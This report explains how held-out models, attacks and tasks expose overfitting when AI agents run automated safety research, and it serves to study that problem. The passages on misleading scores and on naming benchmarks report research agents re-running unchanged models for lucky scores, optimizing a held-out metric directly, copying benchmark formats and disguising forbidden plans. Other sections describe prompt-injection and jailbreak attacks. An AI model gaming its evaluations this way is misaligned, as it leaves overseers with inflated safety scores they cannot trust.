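# Held-out models, attacks and tasks as protection against overfitting in automated safety research

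## Why a rising safety score can mislead

Automated safety research uses AI agents to find ways of making other AI models safer. These agents propose experiments, run them, read the results and revise their plans with little human help. Before an agent can work this way, someone has to turn a safety problem into a number. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to help with something it should refuse) is measured as the share of such prompts that a model turns down. Honesty under pressure is measured as the share of questions on which a model keeps to what it knows when a user promises a tip for a different answer. Success at weak-to-strong supervision (training a capable model when only a less capable one is available to label the examples) is measured as the fraction of the capable model's ability that the training brings out.

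The agent then raises the number by trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score, posted it to a shared leaderboard and started again. Scores rose on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

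A figure like that 85% is the highest of many scores. Chen and colleagues count roughly 150 scored methods and note that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards. They also tested the winning methods on other data, where most still beat the untrained model. A developer deciding whether to trust a model needs this second kind of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

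### Datasets, queries and scores

In a hypothetical search, an agent tries 150 training methods against jailbreaks. Each method gets a score on the same 200 role-play prompts, in which a user asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules. These prompts are the development set, the data whose scores the agent sees and tries to raise. The researchers then test the five highest-scoring methods on a selection set of 300 new role-play prompts and keep the method that does best there. Finally, they score that method once on 500 prompts that carry an adversarial suffix, a string of odd characters that tends to break a model's refusals. These 500 prompts are a final set because they influenced neither the search nor the choice of method. Both the selection set and the final set are "held-out", which means only that the agent got no scores from them during its search.

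The development score is a poor guide for choosing the final candidate, which is a reason to make that choice on separate data. *AIRA_2* (2026), which studies agents that enter machine-learning competitions, attributes part of the gap between their validation and test scores to using one validation set for both the search and the final choice. In earlier experiments that it cites, picking the final submission by its test score, which no real entrant could do, raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had often already produced a better submission than the one with the highest validation score.

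A dataset described as held-out may still have been used to develop or select methods. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents and called it held-out. They then chose which of the leading methods to test further by picking the one with the highest score on that benchmark, which made it a selection set for the later tests. Their final set was a Petri audit, in which one AI invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour over several turns and another grades the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let their agents submit predictions on a held-out test set as often as they liked. This made it a development set by the definitions above, and they concede that it was in essence a validation set.

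A query is one request for a score on a dataset. In the invented search, the development set receives 150 queries, the selection set five and the final set one. If five agents had made 30 requests each and shared a leaderboard, the development set's count would still be 150, because every agent could see all the scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes this process formally. At each step, the agent trains a model, gets feedback on it from the validation set, and uses that feedback to decide what to try next. After many steps, it reports its best model and that model's validation loss. Choosing the next method based on earlier scores on the same data is called adaptive reuse. The reported loss can then be lower than the loss on new data from the same source, because the samples used to measure the model were also used to guide the search for it.

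Raw scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, so researchers rescale them. One common measure is headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

A model that refuses 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% after it has closed half of its headroom, because it gained 30 of a possible 60 percentage points. This fraction is negative if the model gets worse. Chen and colleagues gave their agents the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 is 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, and a single benchmark with no gain makes it zero. An agent therefore can't easily score well by improving on only one benchmark.

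*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced performance gap recovered (PGR), the usual measure for weak-to-strong supervision. PGR uses three accuracies: the weak supervisor's, the strong model's when trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and the same strong model's when trained on correct labels.

PGR = (strong model on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model on correct labels − weak supervisor)

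If a weak supervisor scores 60%, a strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same model trained on correct labels scores 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15 / 20 = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In the study by Wen and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

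Both measures divide by a gap, so an error of a given size changes the result more when the gap is narrow. A one-point error in the trained model's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 if the weak supervisor and the fully supervised strong model are 20 percentage points apart, and by 0.2 if they are only five points apart.

### Three sources of a misleading score

Luck is the simplest reason a rising safety score can mislead. If a model would refuse half of all prompts of a given kind, its refusal rate measured on 200 of them has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 25 prompts, the fewest that Chen and colleagues would accept in a benchmark, the standard error is 10 points. Scores also vary with the random seed used in training, and AI graders can mark the same answer differently on different days. An agent that keeps whichever method scored highest therefore selects partly for luck,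 and the more methods it tries, the more luck inflates the best score. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had re-run an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. One agent, in its reasoning, called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The agents of Wen and colleagues sometimes went further by training with many random seeds, keeping the model that scored best, and using it to train the next generation.

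A score can also rise because a method fits the particular items or models used to compute it. Critics made this complaint about human researchers well before agents took up the work. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports their argument that researchers overfit a benchmark by building models that exploit quirks of its data. A clear recent case with an agent comes from outside safety. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer desktop, asked a coding agent to find 32 tasks, out of 107, that would predict a model's score on all 107. The agent had results from six models. Each candidate method learned from five of them and predicted the score of the sixth, in rotation, and the agent saw the average error. Over 34 candidates, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never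 saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Leaving one model out in each round was a sensible precaution, but it stopped working once the agent could see the error and revise its method to reduce it.

A method can also overfit to a whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents against a single test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions inside the data a model is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that test. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed only 2.0% of the headroom on one and scored below the starting point on the other (−11.9%).

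In the remaining case the gain is real and repeatable, but the score measures the wrong thing. A model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak but is useless. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only for HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the methods that failed a separate check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom, against 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, a similar benchmark, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. The check required models to comply with at least 58% of harmless requests, but compliance fell as low as 6%. Without that check, the leaderboard would have favoured the models that refused almost everything.

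### Splitting the held-out gap

The held-out gap is a method's development score minus its held-out score, on the same scale. It mixes two effects, and a little notation separates them. Let D be the reported development score, D* the score the method would get on average on fresh items of the same kind, and H its average score on the held-out kind. Then

D − H = (D − D*) + (D* − H)

This identity holds for any values of D, D* and H. D − D* is the part due to selection and overfitting, which is how much better a method does on the scored items than it would on new items like them. D* − H is the part due to a change of distribution, such as a new type of attack or a different model.

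The split is adapted from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image datasets and investigated why classifiers did worse on them. They used error rates, so their signs are reversed, and they included a third term for random variation in which items ended up in the new test set. That term is absent here because H is an average over all items of the held-out kind, but it returns when someone estimates H from a finite set.

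The difference between D and D* matters even when nobody has searched for a better method. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. D*, like generalized accuracy, describes performance across the wider population. Searching over methods adds bias, because it favours those that happen to suit the questions used in the search.

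In the invented search, whose results are also invented, the chosen method closed 0.80 of the headroom on the 200 development prompts. It would close 0.68 on average on new role-play prompts, and 0.45 on prompts with adversarial suffixes. The held-out gap is therefore 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. Selection and overfitting account for 0.12 of this gap, a gain that exists only on the 200 development prompts. The other 0.23 comes from the change of attack. It is a real gain against role-play that does not carry over to suffixes, so a developer who expected only role-play attacks could still count on it. More development prompts or fewer queries would shrink the 0.12, while a search that also scored suffix attacks might shrink the 0.23.

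Nobody observes D* directly. In the invented search, the 300 selection prompts give a fair estimate of it, though a little too high because the method was chosen as the best of five on those prompts. If only D and H are known, the two parts of the gap between them can offset each other. Suppose D is 0.80 and D* is 0.60, but the method happens to handle the held-out attacks well, so H is 0.78. The gap between D and H is then 0.02, which looks like excellent generalization despite 0.20 of overfitting.

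Tracking the gap over time helps show how much of it comes from overfitting. Recht and colleagues reasoned that if overfitting to the old test images explained the drop, later classifiers, which had been through more rounds of tuning, should have lost more on the new ones. They lost less, and Recht and colleagues attributed most of the 11 to 14 point drop on ImageNet to the change in distribution. The same reasoning points to overfitting in *cua-speedrun*, where the error on the unseen model was 1.47 points above the development error at the start and 3.99 points above it by the end. The initial gap probably reflects a model that was harder to predict, but the extra 2.5 points or so arose during the search. The prompt-injection result is harder to interpret. The agents never saw the test items, so the winning method may well have worked on fresh items from the same benchmark and failed only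 on the other benchmarks, but confirming this would require a score on such fresh items.

Held-out data can expose a lucky score, because luck does not repeat on fresh items. It can also expose a method that fits particular items or models, provided the held-out ones lack whatever the method exploited. But held-out data alone cannot expose a wrong metric if the held-out score uses the same metric. For example, a model that refuses everything does well on every set of jailbreaks. Wen and colleagues found a subtler case in mathematics, where their agents discovered that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. Exploiting this pattern raised PGR without using the weak supervisor at all. On their mathematics and coding data, high-scoring methods built on such patterns also passed the tests on data from a different distribution.

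## How the development set is kept apart from final scoring

Held-out data can expose a lucky or overfitted method only if the research agent had no way to optimize for it during the search. Whether a dataset labelled held-out meets this condition depends on who can read the data, who runs the scorer, what information goes back to the agent, and who uses the scores to pick the winning method.

### Access rules

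An agent that can read test items can train on them, so most designs start by blocking access to the items. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents get 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve a scientific machine-learning model, inside a container that holds no test data. Their instructions also forbid downloading the test data, since an agent might find a public copy. Only the human operator runs the final evaluation, after the search has ended.

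Development and test sets can share examples even when their files are kept apart. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a framework for AI agents that assist scientists, fixed its test sets in advance and kept them out of the agents' workspace. In a task about galaxies, the researchers looked for duplicates and found that 26.7% of the test galaxies also appeared in the original research data, because the underlying sources overlapped. Excluding those galaxies made no meaningful difference to performance.

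An agent that computes its own score can get the calculation wrong or tamper with it, so *AIRA_2* runs every evaluation in a separate container and hides the labels from the agents.

Hiding the test labels is not enough if the scores go back to the agent. Wen and colleagues removed every label from their agents' sandboxes and ran the scorer on a remote server, but the agents could request scores without limit, so the test set still became a development set. An agent that keeps a change when the score rises and drops it when the score falls is fitting its method to the test items, even if it has never read one.

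The alignment team at Arcadia Impact had the same problem. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes groups of four to six Claude agents that submitted a couple of hundred findings over about 16 hours. Every submission was scored on a "held-out" metric, and the scores appeared on a shared leaderboard. In one run, an agent called the public metric "uninformative" and began to optimise the held-out one directly. Another agent decided that the held-out metric was mostly noise and submitted near-duplicates more than ten times in a row.

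Telling an agent that it will face a further test may not prevent this. A reader who commented on the post had asked Claude to write an algorithm that redraws images as polygons. Claude had to submit 20 solutions for scoring on a hidden validation set, and the reader told it that the true goal was to do well on a separate test set. Its last 13 submissions were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. This is a single informal project, but it suggests that an agent will optimize for the score it can see. The test set was still a fair check because Claude never received a score from it.

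Access to data can also be partial. *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides its data into four parts for an agent that writes reasoning procedures for other models. On the training set, the agent sees every score and the full record of the model's reasoning. On the validation set, it sees only aggregate scores. The system uses a hidden set to pick the winner and a test set of 200 questions to produce the final score. In this report's terms, the training and validation sets are both development sets, the hidden set is a selection set and the test set is a final set. A new procedure wins only if it beats the baseline on both the validation and hidden sets. If none does, the system returns the baseline.

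Lu and colleagues also chose their baseline without using the test set. They compared 18 existing methods, each in six model settings, and took the one of these 108 candidates with the highest training accuracy. They then scored it on the test set. Choosing by test accuracy would have overstated how well a baseline picked in advance could perform.

### The environment of the August 2026 study

Chen and colleagues followed similar rules in building their environment, which covers ten failures: deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of a goal) and concealing uncertainty. Each failure had its own target model, an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each also had three to five development benchmarks, which for jailbreaks covered adversarial suffixes, role-play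 personas and reworded requests. Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the responses showed the intended failure rather than confusion about the task. Each failure also had one hidden benchmark, which for jailbreaks was StrongREJECT.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a web version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the briefing that began each search. The briefing defined the failure, explained the scoring and named the development benchmarks, with the target model's current score on each and a one-line hint for improving it. The hallucination briefing, for example, listed a baseline of 0.577 on RAGTruth, which tests whether a model's answers stay within a source document, and the hint was to use only what the passage states. The briefing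 also stated that the result would be re-tested on a hidden benchmark, but did not name it.

The agent then wrote a program to train the target model, along with a description that it could not change after seeing results. A Claude model acting as a monitor read the code and approved it only if the training data contained no benchmark items and nothing generated by the agent or by a larger model. Any edit to the code required new approval, and the evaluator would not score a method without it.

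After training, the agent submitted the model rather than a list of predictions. In the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, an agent could change its prediction on one test example, resubmit, and infer the correct label from the change in score. Submitting a model prevents this because the agent no longer controls each individual prediction.

The evaluator ran under a separate user account. File permissions prevented the research process from reading the held-out data, even if the agent ignored its instructions. The evaluator returned the headroom closed on each development benchmark, the geometric mean of those figures, and a pass or fail on general capability. Each result went to a shared forum with a copy of the code, so the other agents could build on it.

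Hiding test examples from an agent prevents it from copying them, but the agent can still adapt its method to the scores it receives. The agents received a score for each development benchmark after every submission, so Chen and colleagues' claim that an agent that never sees test examples "cannot overfit a benchmark" is too strong. The winning method from the search against a single prompt-injection benchmark failed on two others, which also shows that a method can fit a benchmark without its designer seeing the items.

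### Why a geometric mean

The geometric mean keeps an agent from scoring well through a large gain on one benchmark. For n benchmarks it is

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

where each c is the fraction of headroom closed on one benchmark, and a negative fraction counts as zero.

Suppose that one method closes 0.90 of the headroom on one benchmark and 0.05 on each of two others, while a second method closes 0.30 on all three. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 0.33 to 0.30, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 0.30 to 0.13. A given gain also raises the geometric mean more when it is added to a weak result than to a strong one. Raising one of the first method's weak results from 0.05 to 0.10 lifts its geometric mean from 0.131 to 0.165, while adding the same 0.05 to its strong result lifts it only to 0.133.

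A sycophancy experiment by Chen and colleagues shows the effect in practice. In one search, agents could use only supervised fine-tuning on public data. The best method closed 41.0% of the headroom on a test of feedback to users but only 1.5% on ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, and its overall score was 6.0%. With three benchmarks, that score implies that the method closed about 3.5% on the third, and an ordinary average would have been about 15%. The unrestricted search closed 67.7% and 33.3% on the same two tests and scored 26.4% overall.

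The rule that one failure zeroes the score is a problem with many measures. In two further searches, Chen and colleagues scored ten safety dimensions together. The untrained models were already close to the safe end on most of them, so a method could easily fail to improve one and score zero despite improving the rest. They therefore took the geometric mean over only the dimensions that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. A method that makes half the possible improvement on one dimension and none on the other nine scores 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. One that makes 20% of the possible improvement on all ten scores 0.20. This formula lowers the score no more for a dimension that gets worse than for one that stays the same, so the researchers added a separate check to reject significant declines.

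### The capability gate

A high safety score counted only if the model also passed a capability gate. The evaluator tested every submitted model on 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following instructions). It rejected any model whose 95% confidence interval on at least one of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

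This rule is lenient. At 70% accuracy on 200 questions, the interval extends a little over 6 points in each direction. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so the two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points. A direct test of the difference between the two accuracies would detect a drop of about 9 points. Chen and colleagues put the gate's threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that passing it rules out a collapse but not a smaller decline. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of the failures, yet all ten passed the gate.

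The gate's 700 questions are also development data, because every submission was tested on the same questions and the agent learned each time whether its model had passed. A method near the threshold could pass on a later attempt by luck.

### Which data chose the winner

The data in the main searches played the following roles:

| Data | What went back to the agent | What the scores decided | Role |
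|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five named benchmarks | A score for each and their geometric mean | Order on the leaderboard | Development |
| MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval questions | Pass or fail | Whether a method was eligible | Development |
| One hidden benchmark | Nothing | Which leading method went on to further tests | Selection |
| Petri audit | Nothing | Nothing | Final |

The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods (the top three on each leaderboard, according to the web version by Chen and colleagues). They then tested the chosen method in the Petri audit and on larger models.

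Chen and colleagues also report that the discovered methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. This claim is about the top method on each leaderboard, as ranked by development scores alone. For example, if the top three methods on a leaderboard scored 0.60, 0.66 and 0.63 on the hidden benchmark, in that order, the second would go on to Petri, but the claim would use the first method's 0.60. Reporting 0.66 would mean using the hidden benchmark both to choose the method and to evaluate it.

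The tests on larger models are less independent of the method's selection. They used new models but included the same hidden benchmark used to choose the method. If some quirk of that benchmark favoured the method on the small model, it could do so again on the larger ones.

Petri was a final test only in the main searches. In the ten-dimension searches, the agents received Petri scores after each submission and tried to raise them. The same was true when Claude Sonnet 5 searched for ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, but the 65% is a development score. Petri's conversations vary, which makes it hard to fit particular prompts, but an agent could still adapt to the kinds of scenario the auditor tends to create and the answers the judge marks as safe.

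### Naming the development benchmarks

Chen and colleagues deliberately told the agents the names of the development benchmarks. They argue that human researchers also know which benchmarks they are trying to improve, and that the names let an agent target the failure and see where there is room for progress. The agents never saw the scored questions or answers, and the evaluator used a private subset of each benchmark.

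The subset was private, but the benchmarks are public. HarmBench, used for jailbreaks, dates from 2024, and MASK, used for deception, from 2025. Claude Opus 4.8's training data may well have included their prompts or papers describing them, in which case a benchmark's name could be enough for the model to recall its format. The monitoring results support this concern. Chen and colleagues found ten attempts to build training data that copied a benchmark's format and eight attempts to disguise a forbidden plan, with some overlap. One agent reasoned that "embedding a wrong belief inline is exactly what the sycophancy_eval does" and planned to vary the phrasing so that it could defend the data as generic. No attempt of either kind reached the top three on its leaderboard.

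Knowing the benchmarks' names can also influence a method's design without any cheating. The three development tests for deception all came from MASK and covered known facts, continuations and disinformation. The best agent-designed method trained the model on questions, completions and false premises, and its description mentions MASK. The best human proposal, whose author also had the list of benchmarks, likewise targeted three ways of giving in to pressure and linked them to the three tests. This similarity supports the comparison with human practice, but part of the development score may come from designing a method around the outline of the tests.

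It is hard to tell how large that part is. In their sycophancy experiments, Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, the literature review and internet access, but not the names. Removing internet access caused no detectable loss in performance, although each condition was a single run. The agents therefore probably did not depend on looking up benchmarks during the search, but they could still have used what Claude already knew. Withholding the hidden benchmark's name removed one cue but did not make the benchmark unfamiliar, because StrongREJECT and most of the other hidden benchmarks are public too.

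## What unseen models, attacks and tasks each test

Keeping data away from the research agent makes a held-out score fair, but what the score shows depends on whether the model, the attacks or the task was new. A method may rely on a quirk of the model it was developed on, surface features of the attacks in the development set, or a regularity in one dataset. Testing a defence on a new model with the old attacks does not show whether it would stop a new attack.

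### Unseen models

Chen and colleagues developed each method on a small model and then ran it again on a model with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. They transferred the training procedure, not the trained model. The distinction matters because 74% of the agents' methods build training data partly from the target model's own answers, so a larger model would generate new data for itself. For all ten failures, the larger model did better on the hidden benchmark after this training than before it, which supports the claim that the procedures do not depend on one small model. The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the procedures work on larger ones. The agents' searches on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters do not settle this, because they produced only development scores.

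A larger model from the same family tests something different from a model made by another developer. Models in one family tend to share an architecture, much of their training data and a way of learning to refuse, so a larger one mainly tests whether a method depends on size or ability. Wen and colleagues think that ideas based on reinforcement learning, which mostly failed on their small models, might work on more capable ones, and that an idea that relies on a strong model's untrained predictions might fail on a small model.

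Changing the developer also removes the features that a model family shares, which can be quite obscure. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one human researcher's proposal avoids the faster versions of a standard computation because they skip a step that the Gemma models need, and skipping it corrupts training. A larger Gemma model would need the same step, so testing on one would not reveal whether a method depended on it.

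Six of the ten larger-model tests stayed within a family. They went from Qwen 2B to Qwen 4B for three failures, and from a smaller to a larger Gemma, Phi or Llama model for the others. The remaining four changed both size and developer:

| Failure | Developed on | Tested on | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
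| Social bias | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |

These four successes are the best evidence in the study that the methods work across developers. If one of these tests had failed, however, it would have been unclear whether the model's size or its developer was the cause. Testing a model of the original size from another developer would separate the two effects.

The choice of small models also limits the claim. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room to improve among those whose starting score on every benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9. A method that works well on a model with a pronounced failure may help much less on a model that already behaves well most of the time.

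Weak-to-strong supervision involves two models, so a test on fully unseen models has to replace both. Wen and colleagues used one pair throughout their main experiments, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model. If researchers replaced only the strong model, the new one would learn from the same labels, and a method tuned to correct the mistakes in them would still look good. If they replaced only the supervisor, the method could still exploit quirks of the strong model.

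A new pair also needs its own reference accuracies for calculating PGR, and not every pair is suitable. Wen and colleagues chose theirs because the gap was large, the weak model beat chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

Pairs of a supervisor and a strong model are not independent if they share a model. Three supervisors and three strong models make nine pairs. To keep one pair fully unseen, researchers must withhold all five pairs that contain either of its models, which leaves four for the search.

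### Unseen attack families

An unseen attack family helps show whether a defence has learned to resist what an attack does or to recognise surface features, such as the odd characters in an adversarial suffix. Either works on the attacks in the development set, but an unseen family changes the surface features while keeping the attacker's aim.

For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise against HarmBench and two sets of prompts from JailbreakBench. One set used role-play personas, and the other used PAIR, an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. The hidden benchmark, StrongREJECT, included a jailbreak family absent from the development set and used a different grader, so its score reflects both changes.

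For prompt injection, the development benchmarks were Open-Prompt-Injection and two sets of attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game. The hidden benchmark, InjecAgent, instead tested attacks on AI agents that use tools. In a typical case, a user asks for the details of a laptop, and the product description the agent retrieves from the shop contains an instruction to email the user's search history to a stranger.

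The top methods beat the untrained model on both hidden benchmarks, unlike the winner of the single-benchmark search. This supports the claim that the defences learned more than the wording of the development attacks. But each result covers only one new benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can greatly affect the result.

Research on attack detectors can measure how much performance drops on unseen attacks, because retraining a detector with a different set of attacks left out each time takes little compute. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to spot malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC on Llama-3.1-8B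 was 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

The classifiers may have partly learned to recognise datasets. Another classifier, using the same activations, identified the dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so identifying the dataset was often enough to classify the prompt. Fomin does not claim that this explains the whole gap. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, and removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the AUC.

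Results varied widely even between similar datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. A researcher who had left out only AdvBench would have judged the classifier much more favorably. Leaving out a dataset is also an easier test than leaving out a family. When InjecAgent was left out, for example, the training data still contained two other datasets of instructions hidden in outside text.

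Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. On familiar attacks, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and more than 80% on three. The researchers also held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and in many cases the probes did worse than chance. A probe that does worse than chance has probably learned a cue that predicts the opposite outcome on the new attack.

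Transfer can also look almost perfect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector on three families of attacks that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, then tested it on a fourth. Averaged over the four choices of held-out family, the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. All four families share a goal, which may leave common traces in their prompts. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so a detector that learned to recognize this pool and flag everything else could also have scored close to 100%.

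Scores on familiar attacks may not predict how well a classifier detects unfamiliar ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that two standard classifiers used in network security, a random forest and XGBoost, each caught 100% of known attacks. On attack families missing from their training data, the random forest caught 76% on average, but XGBoost caught only 40%.

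A new attack family is a clean test only if nothing else changes with it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors on twelve families, found that the published prompts for one suffix attack shared the same request and differed mainly in their suffixes. A detector could therefore have caught them all by recognising the request. To fix this, the paper built a set of 850 different requests in the same attack format and also tested those requests without the suffix.

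The opposite mistake is to change the requests but keep the same attacks. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences against encoded jailbreaks, first held out harmful behaviours, which tested new requests but not new attacks. A further test used four attacks that did not exist when the researchers fixed the defence's prompts, so nobody could have tuned the prompts to them. All four used images, while five of the seven older attacks used text, so any difference between old and new could have come from the format. The researchers then compared only the image attacks in each group. In both groups, the defence's main effect held up for eight of ten combinations of models.

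Even a clean success against an unseen family of attacks is evidence only about existing attacks. As Fomin points out, it does not show that a defence would withstand an attacker who studies it and adapts.

### Unseen tasks

An unseen task tests whether a method depends on the dataset it was developed on. Wen and colleagues ran their search on chat preferences, where a model predicts which of two answers people prefer, then tested two of the agents' methods on held-out mathematics and coding tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method, which had reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat, reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding result was still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

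Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. If mathematics had been the only held-out task, both methods would have passed.

The tasks were not entirely new to the methods, because the researchers allowed themselves to tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on each one, though they did not add or remove components. The result therefore supports the claim that the best method's design works on other tasks after tuning, but it does not show that the method would work with its original settings.

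That difference matters especially for weak-to-strong supervision, because a developer who has only a weak supervisor's labels could not calculate PGR, so could not use it to choose the settings. The comparison with the human baseline is fairer, since the researchers had tuned their own methods too.

All three tasks also used the same pair of models and asked for a choice between two options. A method can depend on details of that format. For example, one of the agents' chat methods, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards the model for reaching the same verdict when the two answers swap places, but a model that judges a single piece of code as right or wrong has no second answer to swap. Success on mathematics and coding is evidence about new subjects, but only weak evidence about tasks such as open-ended writing.

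Some of the hidden benchmarks in the study by Chen and colleagues were even closer to the development data. For power seeking, the hidden set consisted of other games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. For privacy violation, it was the part of a development benchmark on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Success on these sets supports a claim that a method works in new scenarios, but the method could still depend on how the benchmark poses or scores its questions.

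Wen and colleagues also tested a much larger change by applying one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original chat task. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

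The method needed the base model to show clear preferences between pairs of answers, but on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues had tried only a forced choice between A and B, and they suspect that a better way of eliciting the preferences would have helped.

### Cells, rows and columns

The production trial changed the model, the data and the training system together, so its result is hard to trace to any one of them. A grid with models as rows and attacks as columns shows more clearly what a test has changed. In the invented example below, each number is the headroom that a defence closes. During the search, the agent sees scores for models A, B and C on role-play, suffix and rewording attacks, except the score for model B on suffix attacks. It never sees model D or any attack in cipher.

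| | Role-play | Suffix | Rewording | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.65 (held out) | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Model D | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The held-out cell, model B on suffix attacks, scores 0.65, the same as the average of the eight development scores. This zero gap doesn't show that the defence would generalize to a new model or attack, because the agent had already adapted it to model B through the other two attacks and to suffix attacks through models A and C. The held-out score could even be predicted from the development scores. Model B scored 0.05 below model A on both role-play and rewording, and subtracting 0.05 from model A's suffix score gives 0.65.

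Holding out the whole cipher column gives a very different result. Models A, B and C average 0.10 on it, a gap of 0.55. When the model D row is held out, model D averages 0.25 on the three familiar attacks, a gap of 0.40. The score is zero in the bottom-right cell, where both the model and the attack are new. These tests use up more data, since the cipher column and the model D row together take seven of the grid's 16 cells.

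A single held-out cell tests only whether a familiar model and a familiar attack combine in some unexpected way, which does happen. When Fomin left InjecAgent out of the training data, the classifier caught 98.9% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. Here the whole InjecAgent column was held out, and the result depended on the model. Anyone who tested the attack on only one of these models would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

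*SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, includes results for 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence. A researcher could withhold every result for one attack. However, each combination uses the same 100 prompts, so a defence tuned on those prompts would be tested on them again under the withheld attack. A full test would need to withhold some prompts as well.

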